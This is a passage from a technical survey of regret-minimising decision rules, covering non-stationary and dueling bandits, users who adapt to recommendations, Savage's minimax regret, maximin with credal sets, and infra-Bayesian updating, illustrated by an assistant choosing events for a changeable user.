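Their rate comes from a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. Suppose the assistant divides the T days into blocks of length B and forgets everything at the start of each block. A good bandit algorithm loses about √B in each block against the best fixed action for that block, or about T/√B in total. The best fixed actions themselves fall short of the moving comparator by at most about BV over all blocks. These two losses are equal when B = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring constants. With 1,000 days and a budget V of 1, the assistant should start afresh every 100 days and expect to lose on the order of 100 points.

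No algorithm can improve on this rate. In the proof, each block of B days has one randomly chosen action that is better than the rest by about 1/√B. The noise is too large for the assistant to identify that action reliably within B days, so it loses about 1/√B a day, which again gives T/√B over all T days.

The average loss per day is of order (V/T)^(1/3), so keeping it to 0.1 requires that the user's values move by no more than 0.001 a day on average. If V grows in proportion to T, as it does when a user's credence moves by 0.4 every day, the bound is linear in T and the average loss need not shrink.

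The assistant that heard the user's credence every evening had a regret of at most V, or 10 for a user whose moves total 10 over 1,000 days. With only noisy feedback on the chosen action, the rate for the same user is much higher, at about 215. The designer must also know V in advance to choose the block length, but nobody knows how much the beliefs of an unpredictable user will change.

### Doing without advance knowledge

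Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, offered a general way around this problem. Their method, MASTER, runs several copies of an algorithm that works for steady rewards, on randomly scheduled stretches of different lengths. It always follows the copy with the shortest stretch, and it restarts if the rewards look inconsistent with what the copies should achieve in a steady environment. Wei and Luo gave a regret bound of the order of √(LT) or V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, where L is one more than the number of changes. This would match the best possible rate without the method needing to know L or V.

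Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's tests cannot detect a change, however extreme, in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for two actions, the minimum is 143 billion rounds, or about 4,500 years at one decision a second. Until then, MASTER behaves much like a method that restarts at random. Its regret bound also exceeds the greatest possible loss for any horizon up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

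In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in the proof that they know of no way to fix. The proof conditions the random schedule on an event that changes the schedule's probabilities, but then uses the old probabilities. The error does not affect the more specialised bandit algorithms from 2019 that Wei and Luo cite, which also adapt without knowing how much the payoffs change.

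The same group presented a replacement in *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that tests directly for changes in the payoffs. A statistical test compares an action's average payoff before and after each possible moment of change, and a large difference triggers a restart. To supply the test with data, the algorithm tries certain actions on a fixed schedule, whether or not they look good. The assistant would therefore occasionally book an event that it expects the user to dislike.

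On nine real datasets, including news clicks, share prices and clinical trials, this method did better than competing methods. It needs no estimate of how often the user changes, but its theorem covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. The version in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the required gaps. With two actions and a horizon of 50,000 rounds, the earliest permitted change comes after round 74,000, so the theorem covers no user who changes at all within that horizon. The case for using the method at such horizons is therefore empirical. In simulations with the same horizon and roughly 9, 76 or 660 changes, which ignored the required gaps, it still had lower regret than the alternatives.

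Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested payoffs that drift a little every round instead of jumping. Under slow drift, a competing method given the true amount of variation had 3.4 times the regret of theirs in one setting and 7.3 times in another. Under fast drift, the competing method did better in two of the three settings. A user whose mood changes a lot from day to day is closer to the fast case.

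Adding a detector also causes some regret when the user turns out to be steady, because the assistant has to keep checking options that look worse. Suppose the assistant has settled on one event, and the alternative is worth 0.5 less. If the designer accepts a regret of 10 over 1,000 days with a steady user, the assistant can check the alternative 20 times, or once every 50 days. If the alternative becomes better by 0.5 just after a check, the assistant loses 25 before it checks again. A tighter limit on regret with a steady user would allow fewer checks and so increase the loss after a change. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) works out the exact trade-off for a family of problems with one hidden improvement.

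Richer feedback removes most of this difficulty. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) covers a learner that gets noisy observations of how its loss would change if it changed its action slightly. Not knowing how far the comparator will move increases this learner's regret bound by at most a constant factor. If a user is willing to comment on options they did not get, the assistant can adapt to them without first knowing how much their beliefs will change.

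### A user who tosses a coin

For some users, no strategy does better than guessing. Suppose a fair coin flip each morning determines which of two actions the user will prefer that day. The preferred action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the assistant must choose before it learns the result.

The assistant's choice can depend on earlier tosses and its own random numbers, but these are independent of today's toss, so it is right with probability 1/2. Over T days its expected reward is T/2, while a comparator that knows the tosses earns T, so the expected regret is T/2. Because this is an average over sequences of tosses, every assistant has regret of at least T/2 on some sequence. Therefore no assistant can be guaranteed a smaller regret against this comparator for all users.

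Smaller swings in the user's credence cause proportionately smaller losses. If the coin sets the user's credence in dry weather to 0.7 or 0.3, and the indoor event is worth 0.5, any assistant earns an average of 0.5 a day. A comparator that knows the credence earns an average of 0.6, so the assistant loses an average of 0.1 a day indefinitely.

The same coin shows that Hedge is close to the best possible algorithm for its weaker goal. In 1,000 tosses, the more frequent result comes up about 512.6 times on average, or 12.6 more than half, so every assistant has an expected regret of about 12.6 against the best fixed action. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 18.6.

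The argument fails if the user can say in the morning what they want, because the assistant can then book accordingly and lose nothing, however random the user is. The loss comes from having to act before the user has spoken, so for decisions that matter it is worth asking even a user who has answered the same question many times.

### Hearing only which option the user prefers

Many people find it hard to give an event a numerical score but easy to say which of two events they prefer. In a dueling bandit problem, the assistant offers two options each round and learns only which one the user chose. The assistant's loss depends on the quality of both options.

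The designer first has to define the best option. The obvious candidate is a Condorcet winner, an option that the user prefers to each of the others more often than not. A user who prefers the picnic to the museum, the museum to the concert and the concert to the picnic has no Condorcet winner. The alternative is the option with the highest Borda score, which is the probability that the user prefers an option to one drawn at random from the list (counting a draw of the same option as 1/2). Such an option always exists, but it may not be the Condorcet winner. Suppose the user prefers the picnic to the museum 51% of the time, prefers the picnic to the concert 51% of the time, and always prefers the museum to the concert. The picnic is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.51 and the museum's is 0.66.

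Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, use Borda scores in a setting where the pair on offer also affects what happens next. Each of T episodes has H steps, such as the choices that make up a day out. There are S possible situations and K options in each. The user's preferences can change in any way from one episode to the next. They prove that the minimax regret, meaning the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee, is of the order of

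min{HT, (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}

apart from logarithmic factors. With 5 steps, 10 situations and 4 options, and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 1,710 after 1,000 episodes. The greatest possible loss is 5,000, so this is a third of it. After a million episodes, the share is down to 3.4%. If the pair on offer had no effect on later situations, the rate would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or 1.7 in this example.

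The power 2/3 arises because the assistant has to offer random pairs, many of them poor, to estimate Borda scores. If it does so in a fraction ρ of rounds, it loses about ρT on those rounds. A smaller ρ makes the estimates noisier, which adds about √(T/ρ) to the regret. The two losses are equal at ρ = T^(−1/3), where each is about T^(2/3), so in 1,000 rounds about one offer in ten should be random.

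The preferences may change adversarially, but the comparator is a single policy fixed across episodes. This guarantee is therefore as uninformative as Hedge's for a user whose preferences swap once halfway through. The proof also assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all the preferences in advance instead of responding to the assistant's actions.

Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, allow the comparator to move. Their assistant sets continuous quantities, such as how long an event lasts and how many people come. It offers two settings, one on each side of its current setting and close to it, and moves towards the one the user picks. If P is the total distance the comparator moves and D is the greatest distance between two settings, the regret is of order T^(3/4) √(1 + P/D), and the assistant does not need the value of P. If the constant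 factor is 1 and P is three times D, the regret would average 0.2 a day over 10,000 days. The method requires the loss to be convex, so the loss cannot have two separate low points with higher values between them. The designer must also know how sharply the user's choices respond to a small difference in quality.

Comparisons can also fail to reveal an option that is always nearly the best. Suppose a user ranks a picnic, a museum and a concert in that order on some days and in the reverse order on others, and a coin toss decides which. The museum always comes second. Each day the user only slightly prefers their favourite to the museum, and the museum to the last option, but strongly prefers the favourite to the last. Always choosing the museum would add almost no regret. Yet over many days every comparison comes out even, so the assistant cannot tell the museum from the other two. *When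 Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) uses random mixtures of this kind to prove that regret can grow in proportion to T even when one option is nearly the best throughout. The plain coin-tossing user had no safe option, but this user does, and the assistant could find it by asking a different question, such as how far an option fell short of the day's favourite.

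### Users who react to the assistant

The comparisons so far score other actions against the wishes the user actually had. That makes no sense if those actions would have changed what the user wanted. The user in the earlier example wants an outdoor event on 80% of days if they keep going to outdoor events, but on only 40% if they keep going to indoor ones. An assistant that books indoors for 1,000 days matches the user's wishes about 600 times. Against the same record of wishes, always booking outdoors would have matched about 400 times, so the assistant has no regret. But if it had actually booked outdoors every day, it would have matched about 800 times.

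Policy regret compares the assistant's result with what would actually have happened had it acted differently, and is 200 here. It is the relevant measure for non-oblivious users, meaning those whose behaviour may depend on what the assistant did before.

This regret is also much harder to keep small. Suppose one user will enjoy every later event if the first is outdoors and none if it is indoors, while another user is the reverse. The assistant can't tell them apart when it chooses the first event. Whichever it chooses, its regret averages about T/2 over the two users, and it can't correct the mistake later. A guarantee therefore requires either limits on how the user reacts or a weaker comparator.

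Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, do both. Their recommender shows the user a menu of a few items each round, and the user picks one. How much each item appeals to the user depends on the share of their past choices that went to each item, by a rule the recommender does not know. The value of each item to the recommender can change arbitrarily.

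They prove that regret must grow linearly against the best fixed way of drawing menus, even if the user's rule is simple and the recommender knows it exactly. As with the two users above, the comparator can follow a course from the start that does well only later, and by the time the recommender learns which course that was, the user's history has made it unavailable. Regret is also linear against the best mix of items that the recommender could induce in a user with a perfectly balanced history, because offering that mix moves the user away from balance, into states where the good options are no longer available.

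Agarwal and Brown's algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4) against the best sufficiently diverse mix of items that some choice of menus would produce whatever the user's history. The algorithm first steers the user through histories close to an even balance, learns the rule from the choices there, and only then starts to optimise. This works if every item always keeps some appeal, and if behaviour everywhere can be inferred from behaviour near one balance. Without the second condition, learning the rule could take exponentially many rounds, because the recommender would have to move the user's whole history from one extreme to another.

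Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a user whose memory of past choices fades. If it fades slowly enough, and each item's appeal stays roughly proportional to how often the user has recently chosen it, the recommender can compete with almost any mix of items, because forgetting undoes early mistakes. But if memory covers only a fixed number of rounds, and the rule linking memory to appeal can be any smooth function, the recommender cannot compete even with the comparator from the earlier paper.

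These algorithms maximise the recommender's reward, which might be advertising revenue, and by design they manage the user's tastes to increase it. A designer could replace revenue with the user's own evaluation, but that would bring back the problem of whose evaluation counts.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, study a milder kind of reaction, in which the user has fixed tastes but discovers them only by trying things. The system offers two items, and the user picks the one they currently guess is better. A user who has never tried an excellent item may keep turning it down, so the system's early recommendations can bias what it later learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a related assumption about a user who is still learning, but their assistant only watches.

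The algorithm of Yao and colleagues keeps a region of possible tastes and chooses pairs so that each answer cuts part of the region away. It cuts only when the user has enough experience for the answer to be reliable. Regret against always offering the truly best item is of order d² T^(1/2 + γ), where d is the number of features that describe an item. The number γ measures how slowly the user learns, or how erratically they explore. Leaving out d and the constant, the bounds after 10,000 rounds are:

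| γ | Order of regret | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | √T | 100 |
| 0.25 | T^(3/4) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | T | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.5, the user's guesses may never approach their real tastes, and the regret bound is linear. A fickle user may always be in this position, because they may have no fixed tastes for the guesses to approach.

### Regret in place of a shared prior

Assuming that the user is rational would make their reactions easier to handle, but rationality normally means maximising expected value under some prior. Economists who design rules for others to respond to usually assume that everyone involved shares one prior and knows it. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces this common-prior assumption with one about regret.

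In the main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator sees the result and decides whether to approve the drug. The company wants approval every time, while the regulator wants to approve only good drugs. If both know that a third of drugs are good, the company does best with a trial that passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, which is just enough for approval, so the regulator approves two thirds of all drugs.

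Neither the company nor the regulator starts with a prior over drug quality, and the drugs can arrive in any order. Both see each drug's true quality after the decision. The company forecasts the next drug's quality from past ones and picks a trial that would work well if the regulator held roughly the same forecast. Its regret is measured against the best single trial design in hindsight, taking into account how the regulator would have responded to that design, so this is policy regret.

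For this to work, the regulator's responses cannot be arbitrary. Ordinary low regret is too weak a condition, because a regulator with private information could easily meet it while using that information only when the company chose certain trials. Camara and colleagues therefore require low "counterfactual internal regret". This means that the regulator could not gain much by systematically replacing one response with another, even if they knew everything their behaviour under other trial designs would have revealed. A Bayesian with a well-calibrated prior meets this condition, but so do others. If the regulator has no private information and their regret per round shrinks to zero, the company's does too, under some further conditions on the payoffs. Private information can leave the company with a loss that never disappears.

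An assistant's designer could similarly assume that the user responds to proposals with little regret, rather than that the user updates by Bayes' rule. This permits changes of mind that no prior could explain, as long as they add little to the user's regret. It still excludes a user who keeps rejecting, on a whim, proposals they would have been glad to have accepted. The assumption also requires an outcome that both the user and the assistant eventually see, such as whether a drug worked or a day was dry, and a change in the user's taste may have no such outcome.

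## Choosing an action when only a range of beliefs is known

The guarantees of online learning are averages over many rounds, so they provide little assurance about a one-time decision. Suppose the assistant must choose between two actions, each worth 1 to the user if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The user's opinions keep shifting, and the assistant can establish only that the user gives action 1 a chance of success between 0.3 and 0.7, and action 2 a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The ranges overlap, so either action could be better.

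### Three rules for the same choice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, test learning agents on these two ranges. They point out that a Bayesian needs a prior over the ranges to choose an action. A uniform prior gives average chances of 0.5 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2, which favours action 2. A prior concentrated on chances of 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2 favours action 1. The ranges give no reason to prefer either prior.

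Maximin needs no prior. Let C be the credal set and u(a) the payoff of action a. Maximin chooses the action with the highest value of

min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

The worst-case value is 0.3 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2, so the maximin choice is action 2. Randomizing does not help, because taking action 1 with probability q guarantees only 0.3q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 − 0.1q.

Minimax regret looks at how far each action could fall short of the other. If the true chances are p₁ and p₂,

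regret of action 1 = max(p₁, p₂) − p₁

regret of action 2 = max(p₁, p₂) − p₂

Regret is measured against someone who knows both chances and takes the better action. Action 1's largest regret is 0.5, which occurs when the chances are 0.3 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2. Action 2's largest regret is 0.3, which occurs when they are 0.7 and 0.4. An assistant that minimizes its largest regret without randomizing therefore takes action 2.

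If it takes action 1 with probability q, its expected regret is at most 0.5q when action 2 is better, and at most 0.3(1 − q) when action 1 is better. Raising q increases the first limit and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 0.5q = 0.3(1 − q) gives q = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

| Choice | Guaranteed chance of success | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|
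| Action 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Action 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.375, otherwise action 2 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

Maximin uses only the lower end of each range here, while minimax regret also depends on how the chances vary together. If the user's optimism affects both actions equally, so that action 2's chance is always 0.1 higher, then action 2 has no regret and minimax regret never selects action 1.

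Regret also depends on what information the comparator is given. For the user whose credence in dry weather lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with an indoor event worth 0.5, tossing a coin between the two bookings has a worst-case expected regret of 0.1 against a comparator given the credence, but 0.25 against one given the weather.

### What each rule gives up

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, states the minimax regret rule for an act f and a state of the world i. If I(f; i) is the expected payoff of f in state i, the loss is

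L(f; i) = (the highest I(f′; i) of any available act f′) − I(f; i)

and the rule picks the act whose largest loss over all states is smallest. Savage avoided the word "regret" because it suggests that the person eventually finds out what they missed. The statistician Abraham Wald, who founded the theory, had always applied the rule to negative payoffs instead, which amounts to maximin.

Maximin violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose f pays 1 if the day is dry, g pays 1 if it is wet, and the chance of dry weather is again between 0.3 and 0.7. Under maximin, both are worth 0.3. If each is mixed equally with g, the mixture of f and g pays 1 with probability 0.5 whatever the weather, while g mixed with itself is still worth 0.3. The first mixture therefore ranks higher, although f and g were tied.

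Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, regard this as sensible hedging. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns of 100 balls. One urn is known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the known urn whether they are betting on red or black, and no single probability of drawing red from the other urn can explain both preferences.

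Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option has the same payoff in every state. They add "uncertainty aversion", meaning that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. These two axioms and some standard conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and never preferring an act that is worse in every state) all hold exactly when the person follows maximin for some credal set. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their preferences determine that set uniquely.

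Minimax regret satisfies a form of independence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) formulates this as the requirement that mixing every option on a menu with the same act leaves the choice unchanged. In each state, the mixing adds the same amount to every option, including the best one, so that amount cancels out and all regrets shrink by the same factor. However, minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others.

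The statistician Peter Walley based his approach on prices instead. His lower prevision is the most someone would pay for an uncertain payoff, and his upper prevision is the least they would sell it for (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*). The user above would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket worth 1 on a dry day, and would sell it for 0.7 or more. The lower price equals the maximin value. At 0.5 they would neither buy nor sell, so this approach gives up completeness, the requirement that a person can rank any two options. An assistant that has to book something therefore needs another rule for choosing between options the user can't rank.

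A Bayesian can satisfy all these axioms, but only by supplying a prior. Savage points out that anyone who ranks acts consistently and respects the sure-thing principle (which is related to independence) has in effect assigned probabilities.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

Suppose an assistant that does not randomize chooses between options a and b, and then learns that c is also available.

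| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst regret without c | Worst regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 8 | not available | 6 |

Without c, minimax regret picks a. Adding c raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 8, and the rule then picks b, though it never picks c itself. Maximin values a and b at 3 each with or without c, because it considers only each option's own worst payoff. *Choice Structures in Games* shows that the effect also arises with a credal set. In its 2023 example, removing one option breaks a tie between two others.

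Savage reports an objection by the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrates it with a shopper who plans to buy a chicken but, on hearing that the butcher also has geese, buys a duck instead. No ranking of the birds can explain this switch.

One defence is that c is relevant even though the assistant rejects it, because c would have paid 8 in state 2. Choosing a there would therefore fall 5 short of the best available payoff, instead of 2. This matters to someone who judges a decision by what was possible at the time. The objection is stronger if the user cares only about the payoff received, since adding c doesn't change what a and b pay.

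The dependence is also limited, because an option that is never strictly better than all the others in any state can change the choice only if the rule selects it. For example, a new option worth (5, 4) would have a worst regret of 1 alongside a and b, so the rule would pick it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) derives a corollary about decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar one look good. Under this corollary, adding an option worth (2, 4), which is worse than b in both states, cannot move the choice from a to b.

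The effect disappears if the assistant has a single prior. Each option's expected regret is then the expected best payoff minus the option's own expected payoff, and the first term is the same for every option. So the rule ranks options by expected payoff, as Bayesian decision theory does. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the sign that a person perceives ambiguity.

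Savage defends the rule as a way for a group to compromise. The members share values but hold different probabilities, and they choose the act that no member thinks is a large mistake. For example, a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck once goose becomes available. A user at different times resembles such a group if only the user's beliefs change. With credences of 0.7 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday, each booking falls 0.2 short of the better one by one day's beliefs, while tossing a coin falls only 0.1 short by either day's.

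Menu dependence lets whoever supplies the options influence the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses among their projects. A firm that wanted b to win could also propose c.

### A principal who sees only what someone proposes

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) models an agent who sees which projects are available and proposes some of them to a principal, who chooses one or none. The agent can hide projects but cannot invent them. For example, a department might propose candidates to a university. A user reviewing proposals from an assistant with its own preferences would be in a similar position to the principal. Each project is worth u to the agent and v to the principal, both between 0 and 1, and rejection is worth 0 to both.

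The principal has no prior over the available projects. Guo and Shmaya have in mind a principal who faces such a choice for the first time, or whose past choices say little about the next one. The principal commits in advance to a rule for responding to proposals, and wants to minimize the worst-case value of

(the highest v of any available project) − (the expected v under the rule)

The comparator includes projects that the agent hid, so hiding a good project cannot make the principal's regret look smaller.

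Suppose first that the agent may propose only one project and the principal does not randomize. Consider a project worth 1 to the agent and 0.5 to the principal. If the principal would accept it, the agent may propose it and hide another worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal, so the principal's regret is 0.5. If the principal would reject it, regret is also 0.5 when no other project is available. Accepting every project worth at least 0.5 to the principal keeps regret to at most 0.5, and no rule of this kind can do better.

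Now suppose the agent can propose several projects and the principal can randomize. If the agent proposes only the project worth (1, 0.5), the principal accepts it with probability 0.5. If the agent proposes both projects, the principal picks each with probability 0.5. The agent's expected payoff is 0.5 either way, so it has no reason to hide a project. The principal's regret is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the first case and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the second.

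Guo and Shmaya prove that 0.25 is also the lowest worst-case regret any rule can achieve across all possible sets of projects. The optimal rule always accepts a lone project if v is at least 0.75, and otherwise accepts it with probability 0.25/(1 − v). When the agent proposes several projects, the rule gives the agent the highest expected payoff they could have got by proposing one of them alone, and does as well as possible for the principal within that limit. The same worst-case regret can be achieved by letting the agent propose just two projects.

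These results depend on how the principal treats their own coin toss. Guo and Shmaya, like Savage, take the worst case over the unknown projects but an average over the toss. A principal who also took the worst case over the toss would gain nothing by randomizing, and the worst-case regret would return to 0.5. The same applies to the two actions at the start. The assistant's worst-case regret is 0.1875 before it randomizes, but 0.5 once it has settled on action 1.

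The rule also requires the principal to commit to it. When the agent proposes a single project worth 0.5 to the principal, rejecting it half the time gains the principal nothing at that point, but always accepting it would encourage the agent to hide better projects. A user who changes their mind easily may not keep to such a rule.

### From a single action to a whole policy

Decision theory uses minimax regret as a rule for selecting an action, while learning theory treats it as a quantity and studies how it grows with the number of rounds. The two uses connect when one is selecting a whole policy, including how to respond to evidence that has not yet arrived.

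Savage gives the example of someone who suspects that their ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Replacing a sound ladder therefore has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Without any test, the minimax regret rule uses the ladder with probability 2/11, which gives a worst-case expected regret of 1.64. If a free test is right nine times in ten, using the ladder only if it passes has an expected regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Following the majority verdict of five independent tests reduces the worst-case expected regret to 0.08. Savage shows that the minimax regret in problems of this kind goes to zero as observations accumulate.

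If the chance of a defect has no limit, maximin requires replacing the ladder whatever the tests show. Replacement guarantees a value of −1, and any policy that might use a defective ladder has a worst expected value below that. Savage considered it absurd to disregard the tests in this way, and this was his main reason for applying the rule to regret instead of payoffs.

A good policy need not change anyone's beliefs. In another of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% opposed it. They must place one joint bet on the result, but can first look at 1,001 randomly chosen ballots. If they agree to bet with the majority of the sample, each thinks the chance of losing is about 0.0008. After they count the sample, one of them will believe that bad luck has lost them the bet, but neither could have proposed a policy that both would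 have preferred. Two selves of a fickle user could make a similar agreement in advance. Whether the later self would still accept it after seeing the evidence is a question of dynamic consistency.

The ladder and the votes do not change while the evidence comes in, but a user's wishes can. Suppose a user wants either A or B on each of two days and tells the assistant which one only in the evening. A correct choice is worth 1. The assistant chooses at random on the first day, and on the second it chooses what the user wanted on the first day with probability q. Its expected regret against the best fixed action is 1.5 − q if the user wants the same thing twice and q − 0.5 if they switch. The larger of these regrets is smallest at q = 1, where both are 0.5, so under minimax regret the assistant should always choose on the second day what the user wanted on the first.

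If the comparator may also switch, it earns 2 whatever the user wants. Following the first answer now has a regret of 1.5 when the user switches, while tossing a coin on both days always has a regret of 1. Under the rule, the assistant therefore tosses the coin and ignores what the user said. This is menu dependence again, because adding plans to the comparison changed the choice among the old ones. Hedge's bound avoids the problem by comparing the assistant only with fixed actions.

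### Who sets the range

Worst-case rules, which have a reputation for excessive caution, give different advice depending on the range of probabilities allowed. In 1954 Savage described an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Almost anyone at the time would have turned it down, but if the chance of obsolescence could be anything from 0 to 1, minimax regret recommends tossing a coin over whether to take it. If the person is willing to say that the chance is below one half, the rule recommends refusing, because refusing then has no regret against a comparator that knows the chance.

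Maximin's treatment of the ladder has the same cause. If the chance of a defect is at most 0.5, using the ladder only after it passes the single test has a worst expected value of −0.55. This is better than the −1 from replacing the ladder, so the maximin choice now depends on the test result. The policy has a better worst case than replacement if every chance in the range is below two thirds.

Much of the caution therefore comes from the range, so whoever sets the range has great influence. With the two actions, extending action 2's range down from 0.4 to 0.2 makes maximin switch to action 1, even if everyone agrees that 0.2 is far-fetched. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not determine where the range should end. They read the credal set either as a description of the person's own attitude or as the set of distributions that a statistical problem allows. The user should set the range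 under the first reading, and it should come from evidence under the second.

For a fickle user, the assistant might include every belief the user has stated in the past year. A credence of 0.1 stated on one bad day would then count as much as a credence of 0.7 stated on all the others. Savage calls the group version of his rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it similarly ignores how many members hold an opinion. He also notes that members could lie about their beliefs to influence the result, and a user who knew the rule could likewise exaggerate one end of the range.

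*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) offers a compromise that multiplies each distribution's regret by a weight before taking the maximum. If the assistant gives half weight to the cases where action 1 is better, the probability of taking action 1 falls from 0.375 to about 0.23. Someone must choose the weights, which is nearly as hard as choosing a prior.

Widening a range can also harm other people. Singh and colleagues study a regulator who must decide which test results count as non-compliant. They prove that the regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set. If the regulator fails every provider that misses any one of several standards, the non-compliant set usually has gaps, because a mixture of two failing systems may pass. The regulator can close the gaps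 by adding all mixtures to the set, but this shuts out some compliant providers.

How much an agent loses by being cautious depends on how common the danger actually is. Aryal and colleagues simulated a choice between two options. In dangerous worlds, the better-looking option occasionally lost 1,000 points. Their worst-case agent did not assign a probability to being in such a world. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, its median regret was 9.60, against 609.60 for a Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at only 1%. When 1% were dangerous, its median regret was 39.60, against 0.40 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

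Savage's test for using minimax regret was whether its guaranteed limit on loss is small compared with what other reasonable choices could lose. If so, someone who follows the rule can answer a confident critic by pointing out that the rule limits their loss, while the critic's proposal could lose far more. This answer is convincing for five tests on a ladder, where the limit is 0.08 and the possible loss from using the ladder untested is 9. It is less convincing for the two actions, where randomizing limits the expected regret to 0.1875 and taking action 2 limits it to 0.3.

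## Updating a range of beliefs as evidence arrives

An assistant that works with a range of beliefs has to revise the range as it learns more. A Bayesian revises one distribution by Bayes' rule, and the obvious extension is to apply the rule to every distribution in the credal set. If the assistant also chooses plans by maximin, this can make it drop a good plan when it receives evidence that the plan already allowed for.

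### An urn with 90 balls

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the assistant only whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the assistant gets 1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the assistant bets on red or black and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let β be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has 2/3 − β. A plan to bet on black succeeds if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 for every β. A plan to bet on red succeeds if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability 1 − β and could be as low as 1/3. Under maximin, the assistant plans to bet on black.

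The assistant then learns that the ball is not yellow. By Bayes' rule, each distribution in the set now gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + β), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the assistant switches to red. An assistant that always switches like this succeeds only if the ball is red or yellow, so its guaranteed probability of success, calculated before it learns anything about the ball, is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

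The assistant lacks dynamic consistency because its choice after new evidence doesn't match the plan it made in advance. The plan to bet on black was safe because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once yellow is excluded, a low β makes black less likely, and yellow can no longer offset this.

The same numbers could apply to a user who has a 1/3 chance of wanting a concert tomorrow and will otherwise want a picnic or an evening at home, with the split of the remaining 2/3 unknown. An evening at home needs no booking, so a plan to book something matters only if the user goes out. Yet an assistant that had planned to book the picnic would switch to the concert on learning that the user was going out.

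Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a similar urn to show that no simple change to the rule will help. If yellow pays 0 instead of 1, the best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, while black guarantees nothing. Once the assistant knows that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same bets with the same evidence in both versions of the problem. A rule that considers only what can still happen must choose the same bet in both, so it departs from one of the two plans.

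### Keeping the value of excluded outcomes

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) treats updating as an operation on preferences. To compare two bets after learning "not yellow", a person assigns both the same payoff on yellow and ranks them by their original preferences. If that payoff is what yellow would actually have paid, this is the same comparison they made in advance, so they keep to their original plan.

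Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, builds this into the beliefs themselves. Aryal and colleagues describe the version they programmed. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. The pair gives a payoff function f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

and the assistant uses the lowest value over all pairs. Let L equal 1 for outcomes consistent with the evidence and 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff in each outcome. The update is

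(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ × E_μ[(1 − L)g])

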